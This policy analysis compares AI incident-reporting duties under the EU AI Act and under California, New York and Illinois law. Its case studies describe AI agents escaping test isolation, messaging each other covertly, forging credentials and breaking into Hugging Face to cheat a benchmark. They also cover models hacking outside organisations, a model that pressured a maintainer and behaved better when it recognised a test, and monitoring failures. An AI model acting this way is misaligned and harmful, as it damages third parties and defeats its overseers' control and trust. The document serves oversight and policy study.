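| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage, by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
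| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time allowed for reporting a death is twice that for a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread to other victims while the authorities wait for the report, and because it often takes longer to learn whether a model contributed to a death.

The reporting period starts on the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose a man dies on 1 March, and on 1 June his family's lawyer shows the developer that he had followed its chatbot's medical advice. The report is due by 11 June. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may never become aware of one. Similarly, carmakers whose vehicles transmit no crash data learn of fewer crashes. To limit this problem, signatories to the code promise to check police and media reports,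 social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report incidents.

The first report must contain seven items, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material is available that shows the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
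- what it recommends that the authorities do

If some of this information is missing, the developer notes that in the report. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds a root-cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An incident counts as resolved when the developer has taken corrective measures, so the developer largely decides when the 60 days begin. The code sets no limit on how long an incident can stay open.

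The final report must also describe any patterns from monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The reporting commitment doesn't cover near misses anywhere else, so a developer would not have to report them until an incident caused serious harm. Under a rule like this, the authorities would have learned of the United crew's narrow escape near Dulles in 1974 only after the TWA crash.

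Developers must keep their records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the record, whichever is later. According to the code, they should collect information before anything goes wrong, because the evidence may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

On 4 November 2025, three months after the duty took effect, the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields match the information that the ninth commitment requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would make reporting consistent and transparent. Using the same form can make reports easier to compare, but companies may still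 disagree about which incidents to report.

The code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which a company that reports a breach does not automatically face a penalty, but expresses doubt that the principle will hold in practice. The code's principle is much weaker than the protection American pilots get from the ASRS. The reporting commitment does not promise that the AI Office won't use a report as the starting point for an enforcement case.

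### Who reports when a hospital tool fails

Article 73 of the Act creates a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. The company that sells the finished system must report serious incidents to a national authority. The deadlines are 2 days for the most serious disruptions and for widespread infringements, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The company may send an incomplete report first, but it must investigate the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes this duty as the core of the EU's system for monitoring AI after it reaches the market.

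In an invented example, a software company builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The tool reads nurses' notes and ranks patients by urgency. One evening it gives a man with chest pain a low priority, and he dies in the waiting room. Three organisations may then have to report his death:

| Who reports | To whom | When | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital, as deployer | The tool's maker first, then the national authority | Immediately | Article 26 |
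| The tool's maker | The national authority | Within 10 days | Article 73 |
| The model's developer | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Within 10 days of learning that its model was involved | Article 55 and the code |

Information is most likely to be lost between the tool's maker and the model's developer. The maker may not contact the developer, either because it blames its own software or because the two compete. The developer would then not know that it had anything to report. The national authority would know about the death but might see only one faulty product, while the AI Office, with reports from several countries, could see that the model was faulty. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on these models. The tool's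 maker could therefore also contact the Office directly.

Other laws can change who reports what. If the tool counts as a medical device, its maker reports the death under the EU's medical device rules, which have their own 10-day deadline. Article 73 then requires a second report only if the incident infringed fundamental rights, for example because the tool consistently ranked patients from one ethnic group too low. If the incident also exposed patients' records, the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

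Much of this had not yet taken effect in 2026. Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed key requirements until December 2027, as Massa, Grech and Scicluna explain. It did not delay the duties of general-purpose model developers, which Reed Smith lists among the rules that the authorities could enforce from 2 August 2026.

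The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but the draft expressly leaves out the duty in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). Latham & Watkins advises companies with both duties to align their procedures where they can.

### What the Commission can order and fine

For its first year, the reporting duty carried no penalty. The Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

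When a report arrives, the Commission can ask for more documents and test the model itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to comply with the basic duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. If its tests have raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which covers the most drastic deployment corrections.

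The Act calls these orders "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. Before making a request, the AI Office can open talks with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for failing to report a serious incident or for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its questions, but it must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. When it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under the code.

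These penalties are large enough to matter, but they can also discourage reports when the law is unclear. A developer that reports a doubtful case invites questions about its safeguards, while one that doesn't report it risks a fine only if someone else discovers the incident and the Commission then proves that the definition covered it.

### What is known about the reports

The Act requires the Commission to keep developers' confidential information secret, so most of what the public knows about reports comes from companies and journalists. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had not filed a report on two other incidents by 18 September 2026. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry,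 in May.

Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

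Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, but it does not mean the company broke the law. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents at RubyGems caused none of the harms in Article 3(49). Even if the researchers are right, a failed attack would probably be a near miss, and the company did not have to report a near miss alone.

The Commission has since taken a firmer line. In early September it urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and had sent them formal requests for information. Anthropic's model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged these insufficient. The outcome may show how broadly the Commission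 interprets the definition and the research exemption, though only the EU's courts can settle either question.

### Investigation, shared lessons and overlapping laws

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation or regular sharing of lessons with other developers. The developer investigates its own incident and writes the root-cause analysis. This makes sense as a first step because the developer has the logs and knows the model, but it may also have the most to lose from an honest analysis, for example if the cause was its own decision to skip a test.

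The Commission can investigate for itself. It can demand documents and test models, using outside experts if it chooses, and the AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser to support this work, according to Mätzler. But the Commission may choose not to use these powers, whereas the American NTSB routinely investigates air accidents. Testing a model is also a poor substitute for investigating an incident. A test might show that a triage tool's model often misjudges chest pain, but not which warning the staff saw on the night a patient died.

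The lack of sharing is harder to defend. Under the code, developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to reduce systemic risk, but the code contains no similar commitment for incident reports. The Commission says its guidance on Article 73 will promote transparency and follow the OECD's reporting framework where possible. Common categories could help authorities in different countries combine their figures, but other developers could not learn from them how an agent got out of its test environment.

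The Commission has done more to address overlapping laws. When it published the draft guidance on Article 73, it asked companies for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting rules. Financial companies already report technology failures under a law called DORA. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft would require them, like makers of medical devices, to send an extra report under the AI Act only for infringements of fundamental rights. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU cybersecurity and data protection laws.

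Article 55 has no such exception for incidents that another law already covers. If a developer's agent broke into a company and copied its customer files, the developer might have to report the breach to the AI Office within five days. The company would normally have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours, and perhaps a cybersecurity authority sooner. Each authority would receive different information about the incident, and the company would have to report first even though it would probably know less than the developer about why the agent did it.

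## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 to 2027

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts how the state should govern the most capable AI models. The resulting *California Report* of June 2025 argued that government should collect reports of harm from AI, as it already does for vaccines and aircraft, but took no position on any particular bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require such reports. All three use the same definition of a reportable incident, which is in most respects much narrower than the EU's.

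### Why California's advisers wanted incident reports

In their report, Bommasani and colleagues use the medical term "adverse event reporting". They argue that nobody can list every danger of a new technology in advance, so a regulator should collect reports of bad outcomes and use them to learn about the causes. Reports may also reveal a weakness shared by several companies' systems, or lead a company to fix a fault before it causes an expensive accident.

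Bommasani and colleagues expect the cost to companies to be fairly low, because a company only has to file a report when an event happens. The government may pay more. One estimate put the federal cybersecurity agency's cost of handling compulsory cyberattack reports in the billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably far greater.

The report mainly recommends starting with a small, narrowly defined set of harms and widening it as incident reports come in. Some reporting systems in other fields were too broad, and important reports got lost among minor ones. California's legislature has widened its data breach law several times as new threats appeared. The report also recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and suggests that agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers.

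### Who must report in California

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

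The act requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

The California act's reporting duty applies whether or not a model has been released. An incident can qualify even if only the developer's own staff use the model, and the reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved. The act is clearer on this point than the EU's, which exempts some testing before a model reaches the market.

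### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act lists four kinds of event:

- **Compromised weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
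- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the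 same form.

These conditions exclude many incidents. In the invented case of the triage tool and the man who died in the waiting room, EU law would require the model's developer to report the death once it learned that its model was involved. California law probably would not, because the model gave a bad answer but nobody had lost control of it. On the most natural reading, the conditions would also exclude a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent that cost its victims $900 million but injured nobody.

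Other parts of the definition are broad. Compromised weights or loss of control qualifies if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an agent that ignored an instruction and hurt a warehouse worker had only malfunctioned.

Only the rule on deception covers events in which nobody has come to harm, so it is the closest the act comes to a near-miss rule. But the developer has to decide whether its model's behaviour demonstrates a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. If a model falsified its logs to hide a shortcut in a coding task, staff could reasonably disagree about whether it had met that threshold.

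Bommasani and colleagues wanted regular reviews of the reporting criteria. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

### What happens to a report in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

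Members of the public may also report incidents to the office. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The form has to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An ordinary user would struggle to explain why the event qualifies, since that may require knowing how much computing power went into the model.

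The EU's code calls for much more than these four items. The act doesn't require a developer to name the model, describe the repairs it made or investigate the root cause. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, so a vague report filed on day 15 can stay vague.

The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. The legislature said they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the governor and legislature a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. If only two or three developers file reports in a year,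 the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

The act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records law, but it has no safe harbour guaranteeing that the attorney general won't use a report against the company that filed it. A developer that volunteered a report of something less serious might not be able to rely on the exemption.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could be fined. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53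 does protect some whistleblowers, though, and it requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard also breaks California's law. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could end up enforcing a duty to file reports that it never receives.

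### New York keeps its deadline and narrows its definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began with a broader definition of reportable incidents. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version covered both actual harm and events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. These events included unauthorised access to a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The penalty for a first violation could be up to $10 million.

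Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

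The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. The amended act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The amendment lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large developers.

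New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by prolonging its internal inquiry. If staff find strong evidence on 1 March that their model escaped control and injured someone, and the inquiry confirms it on 10 March, the New York report is due on 4 March. The California report is due on 16 March, or on 25 March if the developer can argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the inquiry ended.

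Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must produce yearly summaries from 2028. An equivalent federal rule can replace the state's reporting duty, as in California, but the developer must send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities.

New York's office can also write rules that require more information, including about what happens after an incident. These rules could ask for the root-cause analysis that California's form leaves out.

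New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened the portal on 10 November 2026. A developer has to identify its main owners and name three contacts for official inquiries, so the office should know whom to contact after an incident. Operating without a current registration costs $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act a week after the portal opened.

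### Illinois adds a second recipient and audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It covers the same four kinds of incident, sets a 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and has the same maximum penalties as New York's law. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can sue them.

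The start date for incident reporting under the Illinois act is not entirely clear. Wilson Sonsini says most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the reporting section sets no later date. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028. A cautious developer would assume the earlier date.

From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section on safety frameworks, including its own procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The audit doesn't cover the separate section on reporting. An auditor who reads the incident files might well find an event that the company should have reported, but the act doesn't require auditors to look for unreported events.

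A federal reporting duty can replace the Illinois one only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits. A federal law that copied California's reporting rules exactly would therefore not be enough.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
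| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public records law; yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt; yearly summary from 2028 | Exempt; yearly summary by 2029 |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
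| Equivalent federal rule | Can replace the state's; no copy to the state | Can replace the state's; copy to the state | Can replace the state's only if it also requires audits |

### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt yet

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The company sells online access to the model but had kept the weights secret. The thief can now run a private copy without filters or account checks, though nobody has been hurt so far.

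None of the three laws requires a report of the theft. The rule on compromised weights applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and no catastrophe has happened. The thief got past the company's security without help from the model, so the rules on deception and loss of control don't apply either. The 24-hour deadline covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't apply even if the company expects an attack within days.

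If the thief uses the copy to disable a hospital's equipment and a patient is injured, the theft becomes reportable. But the copy runs on the thief's computers, where the developer has no logs, so it may never connect the injury to the theft. Even if it does, a warning would come too late for that hospital.

Suppose instead that the model falsified the records its monitors read and then sent its own weights to an outside server. All three states would require a report, even before anyone was hurt, if this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe and wasn't part of a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Although it is reasonable to worry more about a model that deceives its developer than about a burglar, either case may leave someone outside the company with a dangerous model, and the state would hear only about the first.

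Lawmakers could have used wider tests. New York's original act could have covered a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, if the theft suggested that the model might cause critical harm. The whistleblower rules in California's act use a wider definition, under which damage to property is enough. The EU's code also covers a theft of weights that hurt nobody.

### Is the threshold too high?

One argument for a high threshold is that a low one could produce too many reports. A rule that covered every unauthorised login like the freight agent's could bring in a hundred reports a day about a single fault, and the office's staff might then miss an important one. But a state could avoid most of this by asking for one report per fault, with a count of the cases.

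A high threshold also reduces the burden on companies. That matters most for a small developer in an emergency, when the people who could write the report are also trying to stop the damage. But the forms are short, and few companies train models this large. Writing a few paragraphs within 72 hours is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, since a useful account of an incident may reveal how a model works or how the company protects it. This is a better argument for keeping reports confidential, as all three states already do, than for requiring fewer of them. Some risk remains because a state agency's files can leak or attract hackers.

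Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly favors mandatory transparency over detailed rules that would soon be outdated. These are good reasons to start with disclosure, but they don't support a high reporting threshold, because a state that wants to regulate only demonstrated risks needs a way to learn about them. If developers have to report only after an injury or a near-catastrophe, much of the evidence will stay inside the companies.

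The reporting threshold would be easier to defend as a first step if the states were sure to revisit it. New York and Illinois are more likely to do so than California, because their yearly reports must include any recommended changes to the law. But the officials who write those recommendations will rely mostly on incident reports that met the current threshold, so they will see little of what it excludes.

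### Sorting the reports that arrive

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank on how to implement California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that how the state sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its management of AI risks for years. They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims are in tension, because any rule that brings in more information also gives the office more to sort.

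With the current threshold, reports from developers may be rare enough for staff to read each one closely. Reports from the public are likely to be harder to handle, because people angry about a chatbot's answer can fill in the same form as a hospital that has noticed a pattern of dangerous advice. An office that reads only the reports it is required to read would miss the hospital's report.

It would be sensible for staff to review reports of continuing dangers first, then faults in models that many products share, and then cases where logs are about to expire. They would also need to group reports about the same model, since twenty weak complaints can together be strong evidence. California's four required items don't include the model's name, so the office would have to add a question asking for it.

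NASA's analysts, mostly aviation veterans, pick a few urgent cases out of thousands of pilots' reports each month. A state emergency office would need people who understand AI models as well as those analysts understand aviation. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works at California's office.

From 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to all three states, and each might classify it differently. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law seems to allow this, since the office may send reports to other governmental entities. California's law allows transfers to "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether these include other states' agencies. Sharing reports among officials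 would still not alert other developers, whose models could have the same fault. None of the three acts requires anyone to warn those developers, though New York's office could write a rule on sharing information after an incident.

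## The incidents of 2025 and 2026 and who was told

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Most reporting duties depend on injury, serious damage or a catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, these intrusions caused none of these, which makes them a hard case for the rules. An espionage campaign in 2025 was a more familiar kind of case, in which people deliberately misused a commercial product.

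### Espionage with a released model

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity among its customers in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group had used Claude Code, a released coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

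Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

Hardly any AI reporting duty clearly applied. California's law had not yet taken effect. The EU's law had taken effect, but it was unclear whether the theft of secrets alone would meet its definition of a serious incident.

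Anthropic could detect this campaign because the spies were customers and their requests ran through servers that it monitors for misuse. Developers did not always monitor their own tests as closely.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 the Hugging Face incident occurred while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the trouble to a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, was also involved, but OpenAI was running those copies itself, with reduced safeguards.

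The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to leave messages for each other and to get onto the internet, where they searched for answers. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent reached it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking in to cheat did not raise their scores.

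The agents reached the internet on 8 July and guessed that the datasets on Hugging Face might include the answers. On 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical account. They also used accounts on four other online services. California's later lawsuit put the number of agents at about 700, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

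Some agents wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and took no further part. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. OpenAI concluded that its models accepted instructions from other agents too readily, and has begun training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The known harm was limited to data, access and the cost of the clean-up. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company later found that the agents had accessed five customers' datasets, according to Xinhua. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers.

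### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

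In early July the agents overwhelmed the internal service they were using, and it failed. Security staff found signs of a serious compromise, took the service offline and repaired it. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to communicate.

The United Airlines crew's warning in 1974 stayed within one company, but these warnings did not reach the right people even inside OpenAI. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough, because the agents returned to the same behaviour after the July repair. Someone also had to realise that the message board was more than a technical fault.

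Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

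In its lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office asserts that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But in its first announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) told the public in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The detailed timeline partly supports both accounts. OpenAI noticed without outside help that agents were attacking its network, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own servers, and OpenAI connected the two attacks with Hugging Face's help.

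OpenAI had a better way to catch this behaviour, which was to monitor the agents' chain of thought. It did this in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even so, the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would very probably have caught some of it.

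### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53 covers internal use and had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

That conclusion is understandable given the act's wording. Nobody was hurt, so the provisions on compromised weights and loss of control did not apply, and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

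It is harder to say whether the rule on deception applies, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. Agents forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's systems, which arguably counts as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. The rule excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but this test was meant to measure hacking skill.

The remaining question is whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which suggests that it did. But OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A developer could argue from this that the danger was confined to the test, but that argument is weak here because the test reached another company.

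State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024, Pho reports. SB 53's injury threshold worked as written, so California had no right to a report on the best-known AI incident of the year, even with a new AI incident law.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. If the code's five-day deadline applied, it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, to 25 July. The law in OpenAI's home state did not require a notice.

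Other American officials had to ask OpenAI for information. Fifteen states demanded it on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). By then OpenAI had been publishing its own account of events for almost two weeks.

### Other tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's announcement, other developers reported similar incidents. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and disclosed three incidents. Outside partners had been testing Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, on networks that were not properly isolated, and the models reached the real systems of three outside organisations. In one incident, a model uploaded malicious software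 to a public library that programmers use. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

None of this involved customers' use of Anthropic's products, and there is no report of injury. SB 53 would therefore have helped as little as it did in the Hugging Face case, and it is just as unclear whether the EU's duty applied.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This is one of the few figures in the record with a denominator, but it covers only one company's cybersecurity tests and only the incidents that the review identified.

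On 6 August, Meta said that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company. Meta attributed this to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, a security company it had hired, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline. Meta's explanation is very similar to Anthropic's. Both developers depended on an outside tester to contain the model, and such a developer may learn of a problem only if the tester notices it or the developer later searches the records.

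Anthropic has also disclosed that its models were responsible for 20 incomplete visa applications and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip was discovered about two months after it was sent. Both incidents are minor compared with a break-in, and neither would meet a threshold based on injury. But a false tip can lead officers to question or arrest an innocent person, who would have little reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. EU law might then require a report, if someone traced the tip to the model.

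The fourth developer or tester to report an incident was a public body, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. In July it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that it had found no resulting harm.

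The institute then replayed the situation to find out why the model had done this. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. But when the institute asked it separately about such attacks, it often answered that they would be harmful. A developer that relied on asking a model what it would do could easily have been reassured.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Their training may have improved, or they may behave better when they recognise a test, and the replays cannot fully separate these explanations. Anthropic described the original conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

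The American state laws and the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models apply to developers, not testers. If a government institute's test goes wrong, the developer can report the incident only after learning of it. In this case the institute published a detailed account, which none of these laws would have required it to do. A private tester with paying clients might disclose less.

### How long it took

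The table sets out the dates that the published accounts allow.

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
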